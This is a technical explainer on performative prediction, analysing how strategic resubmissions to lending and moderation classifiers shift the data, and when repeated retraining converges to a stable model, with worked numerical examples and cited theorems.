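| Many lines, defaults | 100 | 280 |
| Few lines, defaults | 900 | 720 |
| Many lines, repays | 450 | 450 |
| Few lines, repays | 8,550 | 8,550 |

These are the counts with kept labels. The divergence of model B's distribution from model A's is 0.036, more than four times the bound. With redrawn labels, it would be about 0.006, within the bound. The large value comes from the defaulters with many lines. Under model A, the only ones left are the 100 who drew many lines again after a rejection. Under model B there are almost three times as many, and the chi-squared divergence heavily weights large proportional changes in small groups.

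A looser bound does hold for kept labels. Let ρ be the smallest share that either label has in any group of people with the same non-strategic features. If the strategic and non-strategic features are independent, then

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ (1/(δρ)) · E[ (f(x) − f′(x))² ]

The proof follows the published one, with two changes. Each combination of features and label keeps at least δ times the frequency it would have if the strategic features were independent of the label within each non-strategic group. Knowing the strategic features also makes a label at most 1/ρ times as likely as it is in the group as a whole. In the example, ρ is 0.1, so the divergence can be at most 0.08, and it is actually 0.036.

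Because of this mismatch, the published guarantee of convergence, which relies on the tighter bound, does not cover the credit simulation as it stands, though repeated retraining may still work there. To make the experiment fit the proof, researchers could copy another applicant's entire record, including the label. If they redraw only the strategic features, they would also need to draw a new label from people who already have the new combination of features. Either change would make the experiment a poorer model of a borrower who closes a few credit lines and is otherwise the same.

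### Deciding which label a resubmission should carry

In a simulation, the programmer decides what happens to the labels when users resubmit, but an operator with real resubmissions has to find out. The operator can do so in four steps.

1. Define what the label describes. In moderation, it describes the text, so a user can change the label by changing the text. In lending, it describes what a borrower later does, and she can't change that merely by changing what the bank sees. If the resubmission is a separate case, such as a post on another subject, it has a label of its own and the operator should use the label-redrawn calculation.

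2. Compare the two attempts and ask whether any of the changes could affect the label.

| Change between attempts | Starting assumption |
|---|---|
| The user swaps words for synonyms or disguises a swearword | Label kept |
| The user removes an insult | A reviewer should label the new text |
| The applicant closes an unused credit line | Label kept |
| The applicant pays off a debt | Between kept and redrawn |
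| The applicant corrects a mistyped income | Calculate as label redrawn |

Correcting a mistyped income does not change the applicant's risk. But because the mistyped figure never described her, she should default about as often as other people with the corrected income, as the label-redrawn calculation assumes.

3. Check the assumption on a sample. A platform can ask raters to label the original and the edited post separately, without telling them which is which. Neither rule would have been right for all of Twitter's edited replies. A bank can look only at resubmissions and compare default rates by the new value of the feature. In the example, resubmissions with many and few lines would default at 30% and 10% if labels were redrawn, and both at 21.4% if labels were kept. A gap of 10 points would suggest that about half of the applicants had really changed their risk.

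This estimate assumes that people draw their new features at random. If safer borrowers are better at reducing their credit lines, a gap will appear even though nobody's risk has changed. The bank should also compare people who started with the same features and ended with different ones, although this can't rule out differences the bank never recorded.

4. If there are no labels yet, do both calculations and plan for the range between them. A bank that expects a default rate of between 10% and 17.3% among borrowers with few lines can ask whether its interest rates would cover the higher figure. The range assumes that changing the features doesn't make anyone riskier, which could fail if, for example, an applicant used up her savings to pay off a loan.

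The third step is also difficult for lenders because they see outcomes only for the people they accept, a problem known as *selective labels*. Courts have the same problem with bail, because a judge learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they are released. The calculations above label every record, including those of applicants the bank might reject again. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on the observed outcomes can end arbitrarily far from the performatively stable model, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. A bank that compares resubmissions therefore has to consider how it chose which to accept. If loan officers approved only the resubmissions that looked safe for other reasons, the observed default rates would understate the risk of the whole group. Approving a small random sample of resubmissions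 would remove this bias but lead to some extra defaults.

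## When users can resubmit several times

A real classifier also scores a rejected user's second submission, which the one-redraw calculation leaves out. A user who is rejected again may try a third time. Extra attempts change both which features appear in the records and which users are eventually accepted.

### Several redraws

Suppose a rejected applicant can redraw their features at random up to K times. The model tests the original submission and every redraw before the Kth, and the bank records the first submission that passes. If none passes, the bank records the Kth redraw without testing it. Mofakhami and colleagues use K = 1. The extension to larger K is original analysis, not a published result.

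As before, g is the rejection probability at features x, C is its average over the base distribution, and the first submission has features x and passes with probability p(x)(1 − g). Each failure before the pass multiplies this probability by C. All K tested submissions fail with probability C^K, and the last redraw then has features x with probability p(x). Adding these up gives

p_K(x) = p(x) · [ (1 − g)(1 + C + … + C^(K−1)) + C^K ]

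If C is below 1, then C^K shrinks towards zero as K grows, and the sum 1 + C + … approaches 1/(1 − C). The limit is

p(x) · (1 − g) / (1 − C)

For any K, a share 1 − C^K of the records follows the distribution of features among the first submissions that the model accepts, and the remaining C^K follows the base distribution.

In the earlier example, half of 10,000 applicants had many credit lines, the model rejected them with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.6, and C was 0.7:

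| Redraws allowed | Many lines | Few lines | Records that never passed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 4,150 | 5,850 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 3,905 | 6,095 | 3,430 |
| 5 | 3,613 | 6,387 | 1,681 |
| No limit | 3,333 | 6,667 | 0 |

A strict cut-off has a larger effect. In the score example with a cut-off of 60, scores below 60 are 0.6 times as common as before after one redraw and 0.08 times as common after five. The next model then has few low scores to learn from.

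The formula covers only the features. If the labels are also redrawn and there is no limit on attempts, the bank expects the overall default rate to fall from 20% to 16.7%. If the labels are kept, all 2,000 future defaulters eventually get a loan, so the model only delays them and the rate stays at 20%.

### What retries do to screening

Random redraws are an extreme case because a new submission carries no information about the user's label, whereas an edited post usually does. Suppose a moderation model passes 80% of harmless posts and 30% of harmful ones. Users edit and resubmit until the post passes, the edits never change the label, and each attempt passes at the same rate regardless of earlier attempts. A harmless post then fails n times in a row with probability 0.2ⁿ, and a harmful one with probability 0.7ⁿ.

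| Attempts | Harmless posts that have passed | Harmful posts that have passed | Harmful share of published posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 65.7% | 40% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 83.2% | 45% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of harmless and harmful posts, so it approaches 50% as attempts continue.

Most of the benefit comes from the second attempt. Out of 100 harmless and 100 harmful posts, it lets through another 16 harmless ones and 21 harmful ones. The third attempt adds 3.2 harmless and 14.7 harmful posts. Allowing a second attempt is therefore worthwhile if blocking a harmless post does at least 1.3 times as much damage as publishing a harmful one. The ratio has to be at least 4.6 for a third attempt and at least 56 for a fifth.

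The platform could compensate by making its model stricter. If everyone makes five attempts, a pass rate of 27.5% per attempt will eventually get 80% of harmless posts published. But a user who submits a harmless post only once now has a 27.5% chance instead of 80%, so the stricter model favours persistent people over honest ones.

All of this depends on the attempts being independent, and they often aren't. A fixed classifier gives the same features the same score every time, so with a strict cut-off, the pass rates stay at 80% and 30% however often people resubmit an unchanged post. Attempts with small edits are only partly independent, since two versions of a post tend to get similar scores. At the European bank, most of the rejected applications stayed rejected despite the loan officers' repeated trials.

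Dependence between attempts also affects who stays blocked. Suppose 10 of every 100 harmless posts are in a dialect that the model always misclassifies as abuse, and each of the other 90 has an 8/9 chance of passing on each attempt. The pass rate on the first attempt is still 80%. After five attempts, nearly all of the 90 have passed and none of the 10 have. A platform that assumed independence would expect retries to correct almost every wrongful block, but they correct only about half.

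### When the rejection comes with advice

Some institutions tell rejected people what to change, a practice researchers call *algorithmic recourse*. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that her credit score is 50 points too low. Her next attempt is then much better targeted than a random redraw of her features, but the advice may be out of date by the time she reapplies.

Suppose the bank in the score example has a cut-off of 60 and tells rejected applicants to reach it. If they get there by gaming the score, the records fill up with unqualified applicants at exactly 60. A model refitted to these records will have a cut-off just above 60, so anyone who has followed the advice but not yet reapplied will fail. If reaching 60 instead makes people qualified, the cut-off stays where it is and the advice still works.

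König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid after the classifier is refitted if, given a person's current features, knowing that she acted on advice does not help predict her outcome. Assuming that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables at once, they find that this condition can fail in only two ways, both involving *effect features*, which are consequences of the label. In their example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs, and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is a consequence of skill.

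Advice to applicants can fail when it tells them to change an effect feature, which reflects skill but doesn't cause it. If the company recommends more GitHub activity, applicants can use software that posts changes automatically every day. The feature then stops predicting skill, the refitted model gives it no weight, and the applicants' higher activity no longer helps them.

The other can happen even when the advice is good. In an example from the paper, with rounded numbers, 500 of 1,000 applicants have a master's degree. All 500 are active on GitHub, and 275 of them are qualified. Of the 500 without a degree, 225 are qualified, and only those 225 are active on GitHub. The company invites anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it rejects the 275 people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree.

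Suppose they all get the degree, and it makes 50 of them qualified. The records now contain 775 people with a degree and GitHub activity, of whom only 325, or 42%, are qualified. The refitted model therefore rejects all 775, including the 500 who had degrees from the start. This happens because the first rejection selected people who were weak in something the company couldn't observe, and the degree only partly makes up for that weakness. König and colleagues report that the advice already fails when people who followed it make up 20% of the training data.

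They also compared three methods of giving advice in simulations, including one that predicted students' first-year grades from college admissions data. Two common methods recommend the easiest change that would reverse the model's decision. In the college simulation, the acceptance rate of people who followed this advice fell by nearly 80% after the researchers refitted the model to data in which such people made up a third of the records. The third method recommends the easiest change that would make the applicant qualified. Acceptance rates for people who followed its advice did not change in any of the simulations.

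The gap is probably smaller in practice. König and colleagues set up their study so that effect features were easier to change, which led the two common methods to recommend changing them. The third method also requires the institution to know which features cause the outcome, and few lenders do. The study covers only one reapplication, so it doesn't show what happens when people follow new advice after each refit.

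#### Competition and a changing world

Advice can also fail when nobody refits the model. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 people competing for 10 places in each of 50 rounds. Each round, the 10 highest scorers won and left, the rest received advice on how to reach the lowest winning score, and 8 to 12 newcomers arrived. *Recourse reliability* is the share of people reaching that score who then got a place in the next round.

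In one version, each rejected person either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability was close to zero when the probability of following the advice was about 0.5 or more and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, mostly because more people reached the winning score than there were places. If 45 of the 90 people rejected in the first round reach that score, at most 10 of them can get a place, and strong newcomers take some of those places. The 35 or more who miss out compete again in the next round, along with others who have just caught up.

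The winning score hardly moved in this version because so many people tied at that score. A lender that checked only whether its threshold had changed would miss the problem. In another version, where people could overshoot or fall short of the advice, the winning score fell when there were fewer newcomers than places. The advice then worked, but people had made more effort than they needed to.

Fonseca and colleagues gave their simulated applicants random labels, so the results are about competition, not who deserved a place. They apply to lenders with a fixed budget but hardly at all to moderation, where publishing one post doesn't use up another's place. The researchers suggest that institutions measure reliability and tell applicants how uncertain the advice is.

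A third problem is that acting on advice takes time. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) show that even advice that accounts for cause and effect and is designed to withstand some change can fail if the world changes statistically in the meantime. They propose basing advice on a forecast of conditions when the user reapplies. This helped in their simulations, but it requires a good forecast.

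### When the next data depend on the last

Repeated attempts also conflict with the assumption that each model induces a single distribution. Suppose a platform receives 500 new harmless posts and 500 new harmful ones every week. The pass rates are again 80% and 30%, and users resubmit each blocked post the following week.

| Week | Harmless submissions | Harmful submissions | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
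| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 850 | 59% |
| 3 | 620 | 1,095 | 64% |
| Eventually | 625 | 1,667 | 73% |

The model and the supply of new posts stay the same every week, so the change comes entirely from the backlog. If the platform trains on submissions without linking those that come from the same post, each harmful post eventually counts 3.3 times on average and each harmless one 1.25 times. A model trained on these records will overestimate the share of new posts that are harmful.

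Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, handle such cases by replacing the distribution map with a *transition map*:

d_t = Tr(d_(t−1); θ_t)

The data in round t depend on the current model θ_t and on the previous round's data. This also fits borrowers who can change their features only a little at a time, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, because their new features depend on their old ones. If the model stays the same and the response isn't too strong, the data settle at a *fixed-point distribution*, such as the 73% in the table.

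An operator that measures too early will underestimate the shift. In one example from Brown and colleagues, a fixed share of the data in each round reflects the response to the current model, and the rest carries over from the previous round. If that share is half and a model would eventually reduce the proportion of applicants with many credit lines from 50% to 45%, the bank sees 47.5% after one round and 46.25% after two.

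Retraining is also less likely to settle on stable predictions. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is a single number, equal to 1 + ε times the previous outcome + ε times the current prediction. Each retraining sets the prediction to the latest outcome, so every change in the prediction is 2ε times the one before. At ε = 0.4, the predictions settle at 5. At ε = 0.6, they grow without limit. If the outcome didn't depend on its previous value, the predictions would settle whenever ε was below 1.

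In another example, one group responds to the current model, a second to the previous model, and a third to the one before that. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three copies of a set of 18,357 borrowers and compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, when all the groups had caught up. Retraining every round always took less time to settle, but retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings unless the borrowers' response was very strong.

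They expected waiting to be fairer to the slowest group as well, but it made little difference. Over the first ten rounds at a moderate strength of response, the best-informed group got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The gap then closed. But the groups began with identical finances, so the simulation doesn't cover people who are both poorly informed and poor.

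These results on settling require limits on how strongly people respond, which an operator can't easily verify. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, assume no such limit and let the data depend on past models in any way. They study learning algorithms with low *regret*, meaning that over many rounds their average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that, in expectation, these algorithms also have low regret when loss is measured over each round's whole distribution, not just the sampled cases.

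This guarantee compares models only on the data that the deployed models brought about, so it is weaker than it may sound. If a platform's rules have filled its queue with resubmitted abuse, the guarantee compares models on that queue, even though another rule might have kept the queue much shorter.

### Attempt limits, waiting periods, linking and appeals

The operator can limit the number of attempts, impose a waiting period, link each user's attempts, or let a human review the decision. The following original analysis compares these options using 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful posts, with the same pass rates and independent attempts. It assumes every user takes every chance to get published.

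| Rule | Harmless posts still blocked | Harmful posts published |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 200 | 300 |
| Up to two attempts | 40 | 510 |
| Up to three attempts | 8 | 657 |
| Linked attempts: after a block, the next two versions must both pass | 72 | 363 |
| One attempt, then a human reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 20 | 370 |

**Attempt limits.** If users get only one attempt, the 200 users the model wrongly blocked can't publish their posts. A second attempt lets 160 of them through. Limits are also easiest to evade for people who don't mind opening new accounts, and users with one harmless post to publish probably aren't among them.

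**Waiting periods.** If everyone persists, a waiting period changes none of the numbers in the table, but it delays users. With no limit on attempts and a wait of 30 days between them, a wrongly blocked user waits 37.5 days on average before the post passes, while the author of a blocked harmful post waits 100 days. Even a one-day wait can make a reply to a news story pointless. A wait makes more sense in lending, where real improvements take months, but a longer wait makes it more likely that the bank has refitted its model and the advice no longer holds.

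In practice, a waiting period also makes some people give up. This reduces the number of harmful posts, but the people who give up may not be the ones the platform wants to deter.

Linking a user's attempts lets the platform treat a retry as further evidence rather than as a new submission. In the table, a platform that requires two passes after a block publishes 147 fewer harmful posts than one that just allows a second attempt, but it leaves 32 more harmless posts blocked. Wrongly blocked users also have to submit at least three times to get published. The advantage shrinks if the attempts aren't independent, and a post in the misread dialect will fail however many times the user rewrites it. If the platform counted those failures as evidence of bad intent, it would make the original mistake worse.

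In the hiring example, linking would help some applicants and hurt others. A company that knew who was reapplying could go on inviting the 500 people who had degrees from the start, 55% of whom are qualified. But only 18% of those who got a degree on its advice are qualified, so it would reject them all, including the 50 for whom the advice had worked. To keep its word to those 50, the company would need a better test of skill for people who reapply.

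**Human appeal.** Of these options, only appeals can help people whom the classifier always gets wrong. If 100 of the 200 wrongly blocked posts are in the misread dialect, unlimited attempts leave all 100 blocked, while a reviewer who understands the dialect and is right 90% of the time leaves 10 blocked. The reviewer has to judge each post before seeing the model's score, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

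Appeals would create a lot of work for the platform, which would have to review 900 of the 2,000 posts if everyone appealed. They also take users time and effort. If only half of the wrongly blocked users appealed, 110 harmless posts would stay blocked instead of 20. The platform could find some of these posts by reviewing a random sample of blocked posts whose authors didn't appeal, and use the reviewers' decisions as training labels.

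## Retraining until the model is stable

Many operators deal with data that shift after each deployment by retraining at intervals and hoping that the changes die down. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this routine *repeated risk minimization* (RRM):

1. Deploy the current model, θₜ.
2. Wait for people to respond, and collect data from the induced distribution D(θₜ).
3. Find the model θₜ₊₁ with the lowest average loss on those data.
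4. Deploy the new model, and repeat until the model stops changing.

Each round is ordinary supervised learning on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ loss(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from D(θₜ)

### Stable models and optimal models

A model that RRM leaves unchanged is *performatively stable*. It has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it induces itself:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ loss(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from D(θ_PS)

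A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which means that each candidate is judged on its own induced data:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ loss(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from D(θ)

An operator can check whether its model is stable by refitting it on existing data and seeing whether the model changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the operator would need to know what data it would have collected if it had deployed other models.

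A model can be both, like the cut-off of 70 in the score example when everyone best-responds. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction to show that the two can differ. Their formula also works for loans. Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups. If it predicted a default risk of 50% for everyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. For each percentage point a group's predicted risk is above 50%, the bank charges that group more interest, and its default rate rises by 0.2 points. Each point below 50% lowers the default rate by 0.2 points. The results for the risky group are below, and those for the safe group mirror them.

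| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual rate after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original rates | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts exactly the default rate it causes. The optimal model overstates the risk by 6.7 points but has a lower error, because it pushes the two groups' default rates towards 100% and 0%, where individual outcomes are easier to predict.

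Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the two kinds of model can be:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε / γ

Here ε is the strength of people's response, L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. In the loan example, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2, so the predictions of the two models can differ by at most 20 percentage points. The actual difference is 8.3 points. The limit is most useful when people respond weakly; with ε at 0.02, it would be 2 points.

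The optimal model may be a bad one for a bank to use. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected squared error into the error in the predicted rate and the unpredictability of the outcome itself. A stable model can reduce only the first part, whereas a model chosen to minimize performative risk can also make the outcome more predictable. When outcomes follow predictions, as in the loan example, this biases the predictions towards 0% or 100%. If the prediction has at least half the weight in determining the outcome, the optimal model predicts with complete certainty. A lender using such a model would drive risky borrowers into default because their defaults are then easy to predict.

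Tsoy and colleagues find, however, that ordinary training on the old data can produce a model that has a larger bias and shifts the outcome further than the performatively optimal one. This happens when outcomes move against predictions, as when drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be busy.

Sometimes no stable model exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it is lower. This could happen with a traffic forecast if every driver stays away when a jam looks likely. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

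### The applicant example until it settles

In the earlier example, half of the 10,000 applicants had many credit lines and defaulted at 30%, and the other half had few and defaulted at 10%. The bank's rejection probability was the predicted default rate plus 0.5, so it was 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. The bank now retrains after every round. Each round brings 10,000 new applicants from the base distribution, and rejected applicants redraw their number of credit lines but keep their labels. The example assumes that the bank learns the outcome for every record, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

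| Model | Prediction, many lines | Prediction, few lines | Records with many lines after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.00% | 10.00% | 4,500 |
| After 1 retraining | 23.33% | 17.27% | 4,848 |
| After 2 retrainings | 23.06% | 17.12% | 4,851 |
| After 3 retrainings | 23.08% | 17.10% | 4,850 |
| Stable | 23.08% | 17.10% | 4,850 |

Nearly all the change comes from the first retraining. The gap between the groups depends mainly on the average rejection probability. The retrained model treats the two groups more alike, but it still rejects about 70% of applicants on average, so the gap stays at about 6 points, or 30% of the original 20.

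A stable model may still be of little use to the bank. The original model has an average squared error of 0.150 on the base data and 0.164 on the data it induces once deployed, which is its performative risk. RRM lowers the performative risk to 0.159, recovering about a third of the increase. But a model that ignored credit lines and predicted 20% for everyone would have an error of 0.160, so the stable model's only feature has become almost useless for prediction.

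The optimal model in this example predicts 22.8% and 16.8%. Because these predictions are slightly lower, the bank rejects slightly fewer applicants, so more applicants keep their informative features. The optimal model's error is less than 0.01% lower than the stable model's, so here the bank would lose nothing noticeable by using the stable model.

If the labels are redrawn instead, people with many lines default at 30% and people with few at 10%, whichever model the bank deploys. If the original model is fully flexible, meaning it can give each combination of features its own prediction, it is already stable because retraining doesn't change its predictions.

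A less flexible model may still change, because it can't fit every group exactly and its best fit depends on the sizes of the groups, which change. Suppose applicants with zero, one or two credit lines are equally common and default at 10%, 10% and 40%. The best-fitting straight line predicts 5%, 20% and 35%. After one round of rejections and redraws under the same rule, more applicants have no credit lines and fewer have two, and the best-fitting straight line predicts 5.7%, 19.9% and 34.2%.

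### The 2020 convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that RRM converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εβ / γ < 1

Three properties of the problem determine this ratio:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The measure is the *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
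- β, the *smoothness*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature that the loss has as a function of the parameters.

A change of one unit in the deployed parameters moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss curves by at least γ, the retrained parameters move by at most εβ/γ to reach the new minimum. If this ratio is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together.

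In the bank's interest-rate example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.2. The prediction for the risky group goes from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8% and 74.96%. Each retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%. With a ratio of 0.5, it takes 10 retrainings to shrink the distance a thousandfold, and with a ratio of 0.9 it takes 66. A lender that needs a year or more to see who defaults would take at least 66 years to complete 66 retrainings, so in practice its model would not converge.

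RRM can fail to converge if any of these conditions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is yθ, the prediction θ lies between −1 and 1, and every outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature and its minimum is always at one end of the range. RRM therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. The paper also gives examples of RRM failing when the loss isn't smooth or the ratio is 1 or more.

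#### Above the threshold, and outside the idealisation

A stable model can exist even when the ratio is above 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite sensitivity if the parameters have a bounded range and the loss is convex. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when the ratio is only slightly above 1. This means the problem is at least as hard as computing equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result concerns the worst cases, and many individual problems may be easy.

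Changes in the data that the model doesn't cause can both help and hinder retraining. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies retraining when the model causes only part of the shift. If a share α of the shift has other causes, the ratio is multiplied by 1 − α, so a ratio of 1.2 would fall to 0.8 if α were one third. But those other causes also move the stable model. A lender that retrains through a recession may therefore stay close to the stable model without ever reaching it.

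The theorem also assumes that the operator sees the whole induced distribution. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there if the ratio is below 0.5. The sample size in their proof grows very fast with the number of features. With ten features and a label, halving the neighbourhood's size requires about 2,000 times as many records. This is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that the model can keep changing slightly after each retraining without the loop being unstable.

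#### Why the condition excludes neural networks

Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the model's parameters, is shaped like a single bowl. Logistic regression, the model in Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, can meet this condition if the designer adds a penalty for large weights. A neural network generally can't, because swapping two of its hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. If one arrangement has the lowest loss, so does the other, and a single bowl can't have two lowest points.

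The sensitivity condition also doesn't suit neural networks well. It limits how much the data can change based on how much the model's parameters change, but a small change in a network's weights can alter many of its predictions, and a large one may alter none.

### Convergence measured by predictions

Mofakhami and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring the distance between models by their predictions. Write ‖f − f′‖ for the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of two models on the base distribution. Their theorem has four conditions:

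- **Sensitivity to predictions.** The chi-squared divergence between the two induced distributions is at most ε‖f − f′‖².
- **Bounded density ratios.** No combination of features becomes more than C times rarer after any deployment. (The theorem needs only a slightly weaker condition on average differences.)
- **Convexity in the predictions.** The loss has a curvature of at least γ as a function of the prediction.
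- **Bounded slope.** The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction never exceeds M.

The last two conditions are easy to meet. Half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², has a curvature of 1 in the prediction for any kind of model, and its slope is bounded if the predictions and labels are bounded. The conditions on the data are more demanding than they were in 2020.

The theorem says that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

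√(Cε) · M / γ

If this factor is below 1, RRM converges to a stable model with unique predictions. Many sets of weights may produce those predictions.

#### How the proof works

Suppose the bank could deploy either f or f′. Retraining on the data from f gives h, and retraining on the data from f′ gives h′.

1. On the data from f, h has the lowest loss. Because the loss curves by at least γ, it must slope downwards from h′ towards h, by at least γ‖h − h′‖² in total.
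2. On the data from f′, h′ has the lowest loss, so the loss can't slope downwards from h′ in any direction, including towards h.
3. Only the data differ between these two statements, so the change in the data must account for the whole difference in slope. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, caps this difference at M‖h − h′‖ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. By the sensitivity condition, that is at most M‖h − h′‖ · √ε‖f − f′‖.
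4. Comparing steps 1 and 3 and dividing by γ‖h − h′‖ gives ‖h − h′‖ ≤ (√ε · M/γ)‖f − f′‖.

The distances between h and h′ in these steps are averages over the data from f. Converting them to averages over the base distribution introduces a factor of √C. A map that brings any two points closer together by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point.

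#### Convex and non-convex classes of models

Steps 1 and 2 assume that the designer can move a little way from one model towards another and still have a permitted model. This holds if the class of permitted models is *convex*, meaning that the average of any two models in it is also in it. Networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, because averaging the predictions of two networks with six hidden units each usually requires a network with twelve.

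In the paper's original conference version, Mofakhami and colleagues claim convergence to a unique stable classifier without distinguishing between classes of models. A notice on the first page refers readers to a corrected version, which keeps this result for convex classes and adds a weaker one for the rest.

The weaker result applies to squared error and to networks large enough to approximate the true average label at each x to within κ, on the data from every model. Without convexity, the argument in step 1 guarantees only half as much slope, so the factor doubles to 2√(Cε) · M/γ. If this factor is below 1, RRM gets within a distance proportional to κ of the stable model that a fully flexible class would reach. The theorem doesn't rule out that the model keeps moving within that distance.

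### What the theorem requires under resample-if-rejected

In Mofakhami and colleagues' version of RIR, predictions f(x) run from 0 to 1 − δ. They record a default as 1 − δ instead of 1, so a prediction of 1 − δ means a 100% risk of default. The bank rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + δ, which rises from δ at a predicted risk of 0% to 1 at a predicted risk of 100%.

For this procedure, ε and C are both 1/δ, M is 1 − δ, and γ is 1. The factor is (1 − δ)/δ for a convex class and 2(1 − δ)/δ for networks.

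| δ | Rejection probability, safest to riskiest | Factor, convex class | Factor, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% to 100% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50% to 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 60% to 100% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 70% to 100% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 90% to 100% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The theorem therefore guarantees convergence for a convex class if δ is above 0.5, and for networks if δ is above about 0.67. At δ = 0.7, a bank rejects seven in ten applicants it considers certain to repay. Few lenders would accept this, and hardly any platform could. The moderation model in the earlier retry example blocked 20% of harmless posts, so its δ was at most 0.2. A strict cut-off has a δ of 0 if it accepts any applicant with certainty.

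High values of δ lead to convergence because they leave the model little influence over who is rejected. At δ = 0.9, the riskiest applicant is only slightly more likely to be rejected than the safest, so replacing the model hardly changes the data. An operator could guarantee convergence by rejecting more people at random, but it would turn away more of its best customers.

Retraining may or may not converge for values below the thresholds, and Mofakhami and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim it will diverge there. The applicant example converges quickly, even though its floor on rejections is only 0.5 and its labels are kept.

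#### The guarantee for each kind of label

This paragraph is original analysis. The calculation of ε assumes redrawn labels, and in that case the thresholds are informative only for models too simple to fit the default rates. If the default rate for each combination of features never changes, every retraining has the same target predictions. A network that can approximate those rates closely gets close to them at the first retraining, for any δ above 0. Its distance from them is at most √((2 − δ)/δ) times κ, or 1.7κ at δ = 0.5.

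Retraining has more to do when labels are kept, which is the case in the credit simulation. The looser bound derived earlier for kept labels has ε = 1/(δρ), where ρ is the smallest share that either label has among people with the same non-strategic features. Putting this into the corrected theorem gives a factor of

(1 − δ) / (δ√ρ)

for convex classes, and twice that for networks. If 20% of applicants default in every such group, the guarantee requires δ to be above 0.69 for a convex class and above 0.82 for networks. At δ = 0.9, it covers networks only if both labels have a share of at least 5% in every group. Real borrowers with high incomes and clean records may well default less often than that. The bound also relies on strategic and non-strategic features being independent.

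These thresholds are very cautious. For the applicant example, where ρ is 0.2 and the labels are 0 and 1, the general formula gives about 4.5 as the factor by which each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model. The actual factor was less than 0.1 in each of the first three retrainings.

### Why the earth mover's distance isn't enough

The chi-squared condition rules out all-or-nothing best response, because users who cluster at the cut-off make the divergence infinite. The milder condition from 2020 would be a convenient replacement, since it allows data to move to new places as long as they don't move far.

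Mofakhami and colleagues show that this replacement breaks the theorem. In their counterexample, a model multiplies a single feature x by a slope of u/ε, where u is between 1 and 3. Once the model is deployed, every person's feature moves to x = εu. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. A retrained model must therefore give the prediction 3.75 at the place where the previous model put the data, which requires

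uₜ₊₁ × uₜ = 3.75

If u starts at 1.5, retraining moves it to 2.5, then back to 1.5, and so on forever. With ε = 0.1, the data alternate between 0.15 and 0.25. Each retrained model is exactly right about the last round's data but becomes wrong as soon as people respond to it. A stable value of u exists at about 1.94, but retraining never gets closer to it.

A smaller ε doesn't help, because although the data then move a shorter distance, the model's slope becomes proportionally steeper and its predictions change just as much. The earth mover's distance reflects only the short movement, but the chi-squared divergence between the two rounds is infinite because their data never overlap.

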